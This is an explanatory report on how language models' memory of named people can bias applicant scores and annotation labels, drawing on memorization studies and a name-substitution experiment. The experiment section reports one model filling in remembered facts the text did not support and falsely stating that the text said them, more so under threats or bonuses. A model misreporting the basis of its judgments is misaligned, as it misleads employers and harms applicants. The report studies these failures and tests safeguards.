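# How language models' knowledge of named people affects their judgments of applicants and cases

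## How knowledge of a person can enter a model's judgment

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes staff pages, news stories, court reports, forum arguments and obituaries, and the facts, opinions and falsehoods they contain about individuals leave traces in the weights. When someone later gives the model a file on one of those individuals and asks for a score, these traces can change the score even though nothing in the file supports the change.

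Remembered knowledge is whatever a model learned in training about a person, organization or place, as opposed to what the prompt (the text a user gives the model) supplies. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes personal data in a model as associations of the form (h, p, v), where h is a human subject, p a property and v its value, such as (a certain surgeon, employer, a certain hospital). An association counts as personal data in this sense if the model learned it well enough for a prompt to elicit it. The model's weights hold statistical associations rather than separate records for each person, and models tend to mix up people who appear rarely in the training text, which limits what they can reproduce about any one of them.

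Most of what outsiders know about the use of such scores concerns hiring. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank candidates from CVs and written applications, usually before any human contact. Its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers who automate recruitment probably let software make some decisions alone. Some of this software uses language models. Talenteria, one of two recruitment platforms in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), advertises that it uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) hypothesizes that many public agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them.

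"Scoring" also covers several jobs. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) separate retrieving candidates from a database, ranking them, judging whether one person meets the stated requirements, and preparing a shortlist. The difference matters for names because, in a ranking, if the model's memory of one applicant moves that person up, someone else moves down. Researchers set models similar tasks in lending. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) measured how a borrower's first name shifts a model's internal leaning toward words of trust or distrust.

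### Five routes from a name to a score

Ruth Pellinger, an invented applicant, wants to run the finance office of a housing association. Her CV has her name at the top and lists two bookkeeping jobs and a diploma. The association's software sends the CV to a language model and tells it to rate her suitability from 1 to 10, using only the CV.

Suppose Pellinger once wrote a respected guide to accounting for small organizations and left it off her CV. If the training text included reviews of the guide, the model may associate her name with expertise and give her a higher score because of something true about her.

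The guide might equally be the work of another Ruth Pellinger. The applicant would then be a namesake, a person who shares a name with someone the model knows, and would get credit or blame for what a stranger did. The model has only the name and the surrounding details to tell the two women apart. Li and Shi (2026) measured which people 36 models recognize in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. To deal with shared names, they had to add each person's role, employer and field to the question, and they counted a fluent biography of the wrong person as a failure. A CV supplies such details too, but nobody instructs the model to use them to tell namesakes apart.

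Third, the material may be about the right woman but false. An old forum thread accuses Pellinger of stealing from an employer. An inquiry cleared her, but the thread had already spread to other sites, which don't mention the inquiry's finding. The falsehood can also come from the model itself. Li and Shi note that a model with no real information about a name may invent a biography when the right answer is "unknown".

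All of this depends on recognition, meaning that the model treats the name as that of a particular person it knows, but group association does not. "Ruth" suggests a woman, and probably not a young one, and a surname may suggest ethnicity or class. Nayeem and Rafiei describe names as both personal identifiers and social signals. They cite the best-known evidence on human employers, a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in which applicants with White-associated names received roughly 50% more callbacks than otherwise comparable applicants with Black-associated names. The employers did not need to have heard of any of the applicants. Knowledge about a particular person mostly affects people with some public information about them, and their namesakes, whereas group association can affect anyone who has a name. The two need different tests, and a remedy for one may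 not affect the other. For example, telling the model that the applicant is not the famous Ruth Pellinger does not change what "Ruth" suggests about the applicant's sex and age.

In the fifth route, the information comes from outside the model's memory. Many systems can search the web while they work, and some recruitment products advertise this. Manatal, the other platform that Privacy International tested, offers "candidate enrichment", which includes collecting public social media data to build profiles of applicants. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from minimal identifying details, typically a name and an affiliation, and assembles a profile of the person in under ten minutes for less than $3, with more than 90% of its facts correct. A search can bring in the guide, the namesake or the forum thread just as memory can, but an operator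 can log the search, read the pages it returned, or switch the search tool off. Switching it off does not remove what the model learned about the person in training.

A reader of the score cannot tell which of these routes, if any, contributed to it. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes this problem in drug research. Cuccarese gave Anthropic's model Claude a table of 100 genes and told it to rank the best drug targets using only the numbers in the table. When the gene names were visible, the model ranked the cancer gene KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", which was not in the table. When codes replaced the names and the numbers stayed the same, KRAS came fifth. The instruction to use only the data had not been enough, and a reader could not tell from any single answer how much came from the table and how much from memory. Cuccarese expects the same problem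 wherever a model reasons about names that its training text covers unevenly, and lists job applicants among the examples.

### Evidential validity

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) study annotation, the task of labeling what a text contains. They call a label evidentially valid if and only if the text supports it, whether or not the label is true. The following table applies their two-by-two scheme to Pellinger's file.

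| | True of the applicant | Not true of the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the file** | Valid and accurate. The CV lists a diploma, and she has it. | Valid but inaccurate. The CV lists a diploma that she never finished. |
| **Not supported by the file** | Invalid but true. The model credits her with the accounting guide, which she did write and which the CV omits. | Invalid and inaccurate. The model credits her with a namesake's career, or with an invented one. |

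In the upper right cell, a model that accepts a false diploma has done its task, even though it has been fooled. Catching dishonest CVs is someone else's job and requires other evidence.

The case in the lower left cell is the troublesome one because the usual checks can miss it. It comes from what Wang and Song call a memory shortcut, in which the model answers from remembered knowledge when the task allows only what the text supplies. An ordinary accuracy check compares the model's answers with outside records, which will confirm that Pellinger wrote the guide. In Wang and Song's experiment, 98.6% of the unsupported labels that one model gave to texts bearing famous names were true of the famous person. The usual alternative is to compare the model with human readers, but a reader who has heard of Pellinger may fill the gap in the same way. Spot checks on random files seldom help, because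 thin files about recognizable people are rare in a random sample.

That figure also shows how a check can miss a label that describes an applicant's namesake. The texts in the experiment described ordinary people who had famous names. For the applicant, a namesake's label belongs in the lower right cell, but a checker who looks up the name will find the label confirmed and file it under "true".

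Scores are harder to audit than labels. "Occupation: accountant" is either in the CV or not, but no line of a CV entails a 7 rather than a 6. Wang and Song treat a rating as evidentially valid only if it reflects the qualifications documented in the file. The obvious way to test this is to change only the name and see whether the score changes, but the test must be repeated many times because scores can also vary when the file stays the same. Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings, ten of each, and got different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. A single changed score after a name change is therefore weak evidence that the name affected the rating.

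### When outside knowledge may count

Outside knowledge of an applicant is not improper in itself. Employers take up references, and applicants expect them to. The ICO's draft guidance page *Verifying candidates* uses "verification" for checks on what a candidate has provided, including references. Vetting goes further. The ICO's *Pre-employment vetting of candidates* uses the term for the employer's own enquiries to third parties, which the regulator considers "particularly intrusive" and unnecessary for many roles. Even so, the ICO's *Data protection and recruitment* describes a charity that may reasonably look through the public social media profiles of people it has selected for interview. The charity tells the candidates beforehand, and they can respond to anything it finds. *Online search of candidates* (2022), a guide for schools, similarly recommends announcing the search on the application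 form, searching only for shortlisted candidates, and keeping the information factual.

In these examples, someone looks for the information on purpose, at a known stage, and the candidate has a chance to answer. None of this is true when a model's remembered knowledge of a person affects a CV score. That knowledge also enters at a stage when it is good practice to limit information about identity. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the ICO's guidance, recruiters should remove names and contact details before they pass applications to the people who draw up the shortlist.

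There is a reasonable case for letting a model use what it learned about a person in training. More true and relevant information generally makes for better decisions. A housing association that learned about Pellinger's guide would be foolish to ignore it, and no one would ask a human recruiter who had read the book to forget it. Cuccarese concedes the point for genes. Drugs against KRAS exist, and a model that takes this into account may well give better advice. The paper does not argue that hiding names improves the results. A rule that a model must never use what it learned in training would also be absurd for tasks that depend on that knowledge, such as summarizing a field's literature.

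Models know some people better than others, and the difference does not follow merit. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things. On average, 12% of the models recognized a given gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, 40% recognized a given ordinary working researcher, and 9% recognized a given engineer from the author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. For well-known machine-learning methods, the average was 92%. According to their analysis, models learn a person's name through a distinctively named piece of work with that name attached. A model that favors people it recognizes would therefore rate an accountant who wrote such a guide above an equally good one who did not.

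An applicant also cannot contest what a model has learned about her. Pellinger can correct her CV or ask a referee to clarify a remark, but she cannot inspect what the model's weights encode, and the association's staff cannot tell her whether it affected the judgment. Fortune (2026) reported a related complaint from applicants suing the recruitment company Eightfold, who say they could neither see nor correct data collected from outside sources. The company disputes their account. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its training text ends at some date and, without search, it has no information about a later acquittal or change of career. Deleting the source does not reliably help, since Chen and colleagues describe cases in which search tools built on language models kept showing personal details after the original posts were gone.

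Human recruiters also have patchy and outdated knowledge, but different recruiters have heard of different people, while one popular model can repeat the same mistake for every employer that uses it. An employer can also ask a recruiter what she had heard. The stronger objection to relying on outside knowledge is that an employer who thinks publications matter can ask for them, or look them up, and add them to the file. The guide then moves to the upper row of the table, where Pellinger and everyone else can see it. The employer still loses any relevant fact that nobody thought to look for. In some kinds of work, avoiding that loss may be worth the risks, but not for a score that the employer presents as resting on the file alone. This fits Cuccarese's rule of thumb, which is to hide names from the model wherever you would hide them from a human analyst doing the same task.

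### What each kind of study can isolate

Language models can memorize personal information, which means they store text or facts from training and can later reproduce them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested a model on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Given the text that preceded each one in the original document, the model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The first three routes require memorization, but a model may memorize a fact without the fact ever affecting a score, so whether memorized facts change scores in practice has to be tested.

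Experiments with known names test the effect directly by putting a famous name and several control names into the same text. A control name resembles the famous one but refers to no known person. It may share the first name or surname, differ by one letter, or match only in region and gender. A good control preserves most of what the famous name suggests about groups, so a remaining difference in the model's judgment is evidence that knowledge of the particular person affected it. The design is limited because it works best with celebrities, who rarely apply for ordinary jobs.

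Name-substitution audits put names that should not refer to any particular person into otherwise identical files. Researchers then attribute differences in outcome to the race, gender or other group associated with each name. Nayeem and Rafiei found that part of a measured gap may have to do with how common a name is or how oddly it is spelled. Models process text in units called tokens, and a model may read "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two, so names that seem equivalent to people can be different inputs to the model.

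A blinded comparison, Cuccarese's method, runs the same task with and without names and measures how far the outputs differ. It captures the overall influence of identity, which is often what an employer most wants to know. But it can't separate the effect of a remembered fact from that of a group association, because removing the name removes both. It can also miss some of the influence if the rest of the file identifies the person. Tests of anonymization address this problem by measuring how much a model can still infer from schools, employers and dates. Reported cases, unlike the experiments, involve real people and real consequences, but usually nobody has run the same file under another name.

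## What models remember about named people

A model must remember something about Ruth Pellinger before that memory can change her score. Researchers test for such memory in two ways. Some check whether a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Others ask for a fact and accept any correct wording. The first method is older, but the second is more relevant to how a model might judge an applicant.

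### Word-for-word recall

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages of its training text, including names and addresses of individuals. A follow-up by Carlini and others, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), measured this memorization. The researchers gave a model the words that came before a passage in a training document and let it continue with the most likely next token at each step. They counted the passage as memorized if the continuation matched the original exactly. Larger models memorized more, and passages repeated many times in the training data were more likely to be memorized. Longer prompts also elicited more memorized text, so a model may have stored a passage that a short prompt fails to elicit.

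Subramani and colleagues applied the same definition to personal details. They chose Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could confirm that each detail had been in it. The version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the details, and the smallest version, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The rate varied widely by kind of detail. The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses, 14% of the IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on their format. Fragments came out more often than whole items. For example, area codes, which can indicate where someone lives, were about five times as likely to be right as full phone numbers.

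These tests prompted models with the text around a detail, whereas recruitment software may have little more than a name and a CV. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) started from names and found that a name alone seldom led to the right email address or phone number. Accuracy was high only when the name and the address had often appeared together in the training text.

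Memorization rates measured in English may not apply to other languages. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), Mishra, Boutet and Magnana trained models on medical sentences in four languages. Prompted with five words, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 distinct passages and the Italian model more than 8,000. They also compared models that had seen a given text in training with models that had not, and for most texts the difference was close to zero. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers did not study named people.

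### Famous, locally known and private people

An award or scandal that a model remembers about an applicant may matter to an employer, but a remembered phone number doesn't, because the CV supplies one. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents dealt with the fact.

A survey of the subject, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, explains why. During training, each passage adjusts the model's weights to make that passage more likely. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to how often it occurs, so a fact that appears in two documents has little effect, and later text on other subjects can undo it. The model can also predict text fairly well without the fact. In the survey's example, a model may learn that a person born in eighteenth-century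 France was probably a peasant, but never learn who the particular person was. When someone asks about an obscure individual, such a model tends to answer with whatever is typical, which is plausible and occasionally right.

Newer work suggests that large models have stored more than they can readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and whether it could recall the fact by asking plain questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Letting the model write out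 its reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the rarer facts and by 11 for the popular ones.

A wrong answer about someone is therefore poor evidence that the model has stored nothing about them. Staufer found that adding as many as four true facts about a person to the prompt weakened the measured association in every model. His explanation is that the extra detail makes several other answers plausible too. A CV might have the same effect, or it might help recall, because it supplies employers, places and dates that may have surrounded the person's name in the training text. Neither study used CVs.

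Most job applicants have no Wikipedia page. Staufer came somewhat closer to them by testing 15 open models on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each person h, he took five basic properties, such as occupation and place of birth, and measured how much the model expected a sentence giving the true value v. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, NLL(h, v). It adds up −log p over the sentence's tokens, where p is the probability that the model assigned to each one, so a low total means that the model found the sentence unsurprising. To allow for what a name merely suggests, Staufer repeated the test with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The score is then

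s(h, v) = [average NLL(h′, v) over the scrambled names h′] − NLL(h, v)

The published formula also includes a generic subject, "this person", but that term cancels out at the weighting Staufer used. The model passes if a true value scores higher than 100 alternatives. The score may still include some group association, because the reversed name "Enaj" does not suggest a woman as "Jane" does.

When Staufer required success with every phrasing of the sentence, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B passed on 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When success with any one phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. A larger model was not always better on lesser-known people. The version of Llama with 70 billion weights passed on 18.7% of the facts about them, and one Mistral model passed on none of the five properties for 46 of the 100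 lesser-known people.

Li and Shi found that, on average, more than 95% of the 36 models they tested recognized a given winner of a Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal. Recognition of people known mainly within one field or region depends heavily on how much English text mentions them. The average was 64% for computer science professors in the United States, 33% for those in China and 26% for those in India. More models recognized professors at MIT and Berkeley than professors at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts. Among these professors, recognition was also 8.5 percentage points higher for names typical of men than for names typical of women. A model that favored people it recognized would tend to favor men in this group, even if gender had no direct effect on its judgments.

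Local fame often comes from a single news story. Li and Shi tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and found that the peak level of public attention predicted whether models recognized an event much better than how long the attention lasted. They suggest that a burst of interest produces many documents at once, while long, steady reading produces few. They did not run this test on individuals. If the result holds for them, a model could remember an accusation against Pellinger that received a week of heavy coverage better than ten years of competent bookkeeping.

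Li and Shi included invented people as a check, and the recognition rate for them was at most 2%. The rate should be similar for real people about whom there is almost nothing online.

### What models associate with ordinary names

The most direct evidence about private individuals comes from people who tested their own names. Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 EU residents for *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026). Participants typed in their names, chose three attributes from a list of 50 and judged the guesses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Overall, 45% of its first guesses were correct. The table below shows how much accuracy varied and how often participants reported that the information was online.

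| Attribute | First guess correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% (101 people) | 87% |
| Native language | 77% (43) | 66% |
| Eye color | 72% (39) | 33% |
| Place of birth | 38% (15) | 33% |
| Academic degree | 17% (4) | 87% |
| Employer | 14% (1) | 57% |
| Occupation | 7% (2) | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% (2) | 49% |
| Phone number | 0% (0) | 50% |

Some of the counts are small, with only seven people choosing employer and four choosing phone number. Still, GPT-4o did well on attributes that a name suggests or that have few possible values, and badly on most of the career facts a recruiter would care about. Of the 30 people who asked about their occupation, 25 said it was online, and the model got two right. By contrast, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave for famous people were correct.

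Two other results suggest that models infer attributes from the name. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was also no higher for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although a rare name should make it easier for a model to retrieve facts about the right person. But guesses were right more often when the information was online (61% against 32%), which Staufer and Morehouse take as a sign that inference is not the whole explanation. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the attributes people most often put online include ones that are easy to guess, such as sex.

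Staufer and Morehouse also point out that GPT-4o was often right about less common traits, such as blue eyes, which would not have happened if it had always guessed the most common value. But the test contained a hint. The model had to complete fragments of answers, and these included the first two letters of the participant's true answer. The other fragments were random pairs of letters that always contained a vowel, so the model saw "bl" only when the true answer began that way. This could explain much of its success with eye color. The model had the same help with occupation, so its failures there are stronger evidence that it lacked the information.

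The eight models in the study also answered questions about 100 people who do not exist. Most models answered less consistently than they did for famous people, but only one, Ministral 8B, almost never gave consistent answers. Consistent answers about real people were not necessarily accurate either. For example, models repeatedly described people as ambidextrous or gave "+1", the US country code, as a phone number.

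Longer answers leave more room for invention. Some of Li and Shi's models never declined a question, even about people they did not recognize. Models can also get facts wrong about published researchers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models were asked for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models responded to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare real ones. If the same is true of people, a model may invent details about an obscure applicant about as readily as about a fictional one. If a model invents a crime, the person it names may file a defamation complaint.

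An employer who asks a model whether it has heard of an applicant may not learn what the model knows about that person. In a similar test, Li and Shi gave models pairs of names and asked which one they recognized better. A model's answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel of models recognized each name, but had almost no relation to what that particular model had shown it knew. However, models almost never chose an invented name over one they really recognized.

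### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

Researchers can trace some of this behavior to a cause inside the model. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, which researchers can search for features, patterns that become active for a particular kind of input. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and co-authors, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it could not.

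In rough outline, one of the two kinds of feature becomes active as the model reads the tokens of a name. If the name is familiar, components called attention heads carry stored attributes, such as an occupation, to the position where the answer begins. If it is unfamiliar, the active features disrupt this transfer, and a model trained for conversation tends to decline the question. To test whether the features cause this behavior, the researchers altered them directly. They could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined.

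*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress the refusal. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The study attributes this error to the name being familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall a specific paper. A slightly known name can therefore be riskier than an unknown one, because the model answers despite knowing little about the person.

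The same mechanism might affect namesakes. If a model recognizes the name "Ruth Pellinger" because of one woman, it may stop treating questions about another Ruth Pellinger as unanswerable. *HalluSAE* (2026) linked individual features to particular kinds of error, including confusion between entities. The effect on scoring is less clear, because the experiments by Ferrando and by Anthropic used questions that a model could decline, whereas an instruction to rate someone from 1 to 10 does not offer "unknown" as an option.

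### From a name to facts, and back

A model that can recall a fact about a person when given their name cannot always recall the name when given the fact. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and co-authors found that models that had learned "A is B" often failed when the question started from B, and called this the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn that Pellinger wrote an accounting guide and still be unable to name Pellinger when asked who wrote the guide.

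The asymmetry persists in newer models, but it is smaller and depends on how researchers test for it. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in both directions, counting a question as reversed if its answer came first in the source text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, reversal made no difference or helped. The models had evidently learned the connection in both directions and had trouble only producing the answer unaided.

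Li and Shi found a related imbalance. Models usually mentioned a well-known piece of software when asked about its creator, but often left out the creator when asked about the software. This probably has more to do with the web than with how models learn, because web pages discuss tools far more than the people who make them. Adding the work to a question about its creator left recognition of the creator essentially unchanged across 11 pairs of creators and works.

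A model reading a CV with a name on it works in the easier direction, from the name to whatever it associates with that name. The harder direction, from facts to a name, matters for re-identifying someone whose name has been removed. The results for GPT-5 suggest that a model with time to reason has little difficulty with the harder direction, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

### Remembering a fact and using it

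None of these studies shows whether a remembered fact alters a decision, because none asked the models to judge an application. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method cannot predict how often the associations they measured would appear in everyday use. There is a similar gap for group associations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that the status a model associates with a name does not reliably predict whether the name will affect its decisions.

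Recall tests can also miss knowledge that affects a judgment. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results show that a model can use a connection it fails to state when asked directly. Rating an applicant does not require stating any fact about her, so a vague association between her name and an old accusation could conceivably lower her score even if the model would answer "unknown" when asked who she is.

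## Experiments that give an applicant a well-known name

Wang and Song ran the most direct test of whether remembered knowledge changes a judgment in late October 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

### The design

Wang and Song took the 1,000 most viewed entries about people on English Wikipedia over the previous year and dropped five that were not about individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty. Of the remaining 995 people, 382 worked in film and television, 229 in sports, 147 in music and 123 in politics. Wang and Song took each person's occupation, country of residence, age bracket and gender from Wikidata. These were the "memory labels", the answers a model would give if it relied on what it knew about the celebrity.

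Each celebrity had up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, a near-miss that differed by a single edit, and a synthetic name that matched only in region and gender. A control with the celebrity's surname keeps part of the input the same, which reduces the input mismatch that Nayeem and Rafiei warn about.

The celebrity's name and its controls each appeared in the same short text about an ordinary person. Some texts contradicted the memory labels, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others contained nothing relevant to the labels, only a detail such as joining a community choir. The prompt instructed the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" if that was not enough, so the correct answer was known in advance.

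The main estimate is the rate of memory shortcuts under the exact name minus the rate under its control:

Δ = (1/N) Σ [yᵢ(exact name) − yᵢ(control name)]

Here N is the number of celebrities, and yᵢ is 1 if the model gives celebrity i's memory label when the text does not support it, and 0 otherwise. If a model tended to guess "entertainment" for everyone, the guesses would cancel out.

Wang and Song first explored the results for 300 celebrities and their controls. They then fixed their predictions and analysis plan, and tested the predictions once on the other 695. This guards against mistaking a chance pattern for a real effect. The figures below cover all 995 unless stated otherwise.

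### Contradiction and silence

The models recognized between 93% and 99% of the celebrities, so they could have relied on what they knew about them. But when the text contradicted that knowledge, no model gave a label that matched its memory instead of the text, even when the text only hinted at the facts, for instance by saying that someone born in 1968 fixed leaking pipes. Claude got about 6% of occupations wrong on such texts, but its errors did not tend toward the celebrity's occupation.

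One model gave a different result when the texts did not state the person's occupation, age or country. Compared with synthetic names, the celebrities' names made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to fill in the remembered occupation by 17.0 percentage points, the age bracket by 14.9 and the country by 6.8. All three differences were replicated in the second set of celebrities. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. Luna labeled her occupation "entertainment" and incorrectly wrote that the text identified her as an entertainer. An employer who relied on that explanation would think the label came from the file.

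Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity 98.6% of the time (354 out of 359). Claude and Gemini gave no unsupported labels for occupation, age or country. They answered "cannot determine" every time, so not every capable model takes this shortcut when labeling.

Several details suggest that Luna was using knowledge of particular people. Names that shared only a first name or a surname with a celebrity produced no unsupported labels, and the occupation effect was zero for the 14 celebrities in the analysis whom Luna had not recognized. Near-miss names produced unsupported labels only about 1% of the time, although Luna had matched 79% of these names to the right celebrity when asked directly. A recognizable resemblance was therefore usually not enough to produce an unsupported label.

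The control names were not completely unknown. Wang and Song removed names that belonged to people with at least ten links to Wikipedia and its sister sites, so names of people known only locally could remain. Luna and Gemini responded that they knew of a specific person for 14% to 20% of the synthetic names. This hardly matters for the labels, because the synthetic names produced no shortcuts.

The occupation effect was much larger for celebrities who attracted steady attention (30.7 points) than for those whose page views came mostly in a single month (7.3 points). This need not conflict with Li and Shi's result for news events, which was about recognition. Luna recognized nearly all the celebrities, so the difference here lies in how readily it used its knowledge of them.

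All three models sometimes inferred gender from the name alone, for both celebrity and synthetic names. Wang and Song counted this as a group association and left it out of the main estimate.

### Threats and rewards

An employer's instructions can make the shortcut more common. Wang and Song added one sentence to the prompt warning that labels would be checked against experts' labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project. Luna's occupation effect rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. When the prompt instead offered a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine", the effect rose to 29.3 points. Both increases also appeared in the second set of celebrities. The effects for Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points under every instruction.

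The bonus clearly rewards guessing. The warning is more troubling because a conscientious employer might write something like it. If a model interprets "accurate" as true of the world, the warning could lead it to use what it learned about the celebrity in training. Under the warning, 97.6% of Luna's unsupported labels were still true of the celebrity, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the harm.

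### Ratings of applicants

In the screening stage, the texts were notes about job applicants, and the models also rated each person's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, "based only on the note". Full notes gave an occupation, age, location and income, while thin notes gave hobbies, such as baking bread, and sometimes mentioned that the applicant had adopted a dog called Biscuit.

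| Model | Average rating of a thin note, neutral name | Change with a celebrity's name | Held up in the second set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | No effect found |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.08 | +0.28 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.70 | +0.22 | No |

Gemini's result matters most for employers because it shows that a model can pass a test on facts and still give a higher score to an applicant with a famous name. Gemini had never relied on its memory of a person as a shortcut when labeling. The two results may differ because the labeling task allowed the answer "cannot determine", while the rating task required a number.

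Luna's rise of 0.22 is less certain. It was 0.36 among the first 300 celebrities and 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) among the other 695. After a correction for the number of predictions tested, the second result could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.14). Since Wang and Song chose their predictions after seeing the first set, 0.15 is probably the better estimate of the effect.

Claude's zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model gave almost every applicant a 5, which left little room for a name to make a difference. Claude might behave differently with a CV that contained grounds for a higher or lower rating.

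Merely mentioning a celebrity also affected Luna's judgments. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised the leadership rating by 0.19 on thin notes and lowered it by 0.25 on full ones. It also raised Luna's estimate of the applicant's income, even when the note described that income as modest. The meeting is in the note, so this isn't strictly a memory shortcut, but the meeting is not evidence of the applicant's ability to lead.

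### When a quarter of a point matters

Because ratings are whole numbers, an average rise of 0.28 could mean that many applicants gain one point or that a few gain several. The average rating equals 1 plus the sum, over the cut-offs from 2 to 10, of the share of applicants who reach each one. A rise of 0.28 therefore equals 28 extra passes per 100 applicants, summed across the nine cut-offs, however those passes are distributed.

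The table below shows four ways this could happen to 100 thin files when famous names replace their neutral ones. The distributions are invented, since the published averages do not determine them. With neutral names, Gemini is assumed to give 92 files a 1 and eight a 2, which matches the published average of 1.08. Luna is assumed to give 30 files a 4 and 70 a 5, which averages 4.70. The examples take the published rises of 0.28 and 0.22 at face value and assume that no rating falls.

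| What changes | Extra passes at a cut-off of 2 | At 6 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: 28 files rise from 1 to 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini: 4 files rise from 1 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Luna: 22 files rise from 5 to 6 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Luna: 11 files rise from 5 to 7 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

An employer who interviews everyone who scores at least 7 would see no change in the first and third rows. With a cut-off of 6, 22 more people in the third row would get an interview. The effect of a given average shift depends on how many applicants score just below the cut-off.

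Gemini's published averages also limit how many files could have scored 7 or higher, regardless of the invented distributions. With famous names, its average was about 1.36, which is a total of about 36 points above the minimum score of 1 for every 100 files. A file needs six points above the minimum to reach 7, so at most six files in 100 could have done so, and most thin files would fail a cut-off of 7 whatever name they carried.

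Shortlists based on rank can be more sensitive. Suppose Ruth Pellinger, the invented applicant for the finance job, ties with five others for the highest score, a 5, and the employer draws lots for three interviews. She has an even chance of getting one. One extra point would guarantee her an interview and reduce each of the others' chances to two in five. If three applicants already had a 7, the extra point would not help her.

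These calculations apply to files with almost no relevant information. Wang and Song give no corresponding figure for the effect of a celebrity's name on leadership ratings of full notes, which are closer to a real application.

### A reminder or a placeholder

Wang and Song tried two safeguards. The first was a sentence telling the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and that it should label only what was in the text. The second, name masking, replaced the name with the placeholder [PERSON]. Either safeguard reduced Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero.

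Masking was guaranteed to produce that result, because removing the names makes the celebrity's prompt and the control's prompt identical. The reminder's success is a real finding about the model's behavior, but it may not extend to scores. For the screening stage, the published figure shows that the reminder stopped Luna from assigning celebrities' occupations to applicants, a shift of 4.4 points, but it doesn't show what happened to the leadership ratings.

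On texts whose pronouns indicated gender, Luna labeled it correctly 85.9% of the time with no safeguard, 77.7% with the reminder and 100% with masking. The reminder seems to have made Luna too cautious, since it answered "cannot determine" more often despite the pronouns. Masking kept the pronouns and removed any conflicting signal from the name. However, masking works only if the software finds every name, and it would be a poor choice for research that needs to know who a text is about.

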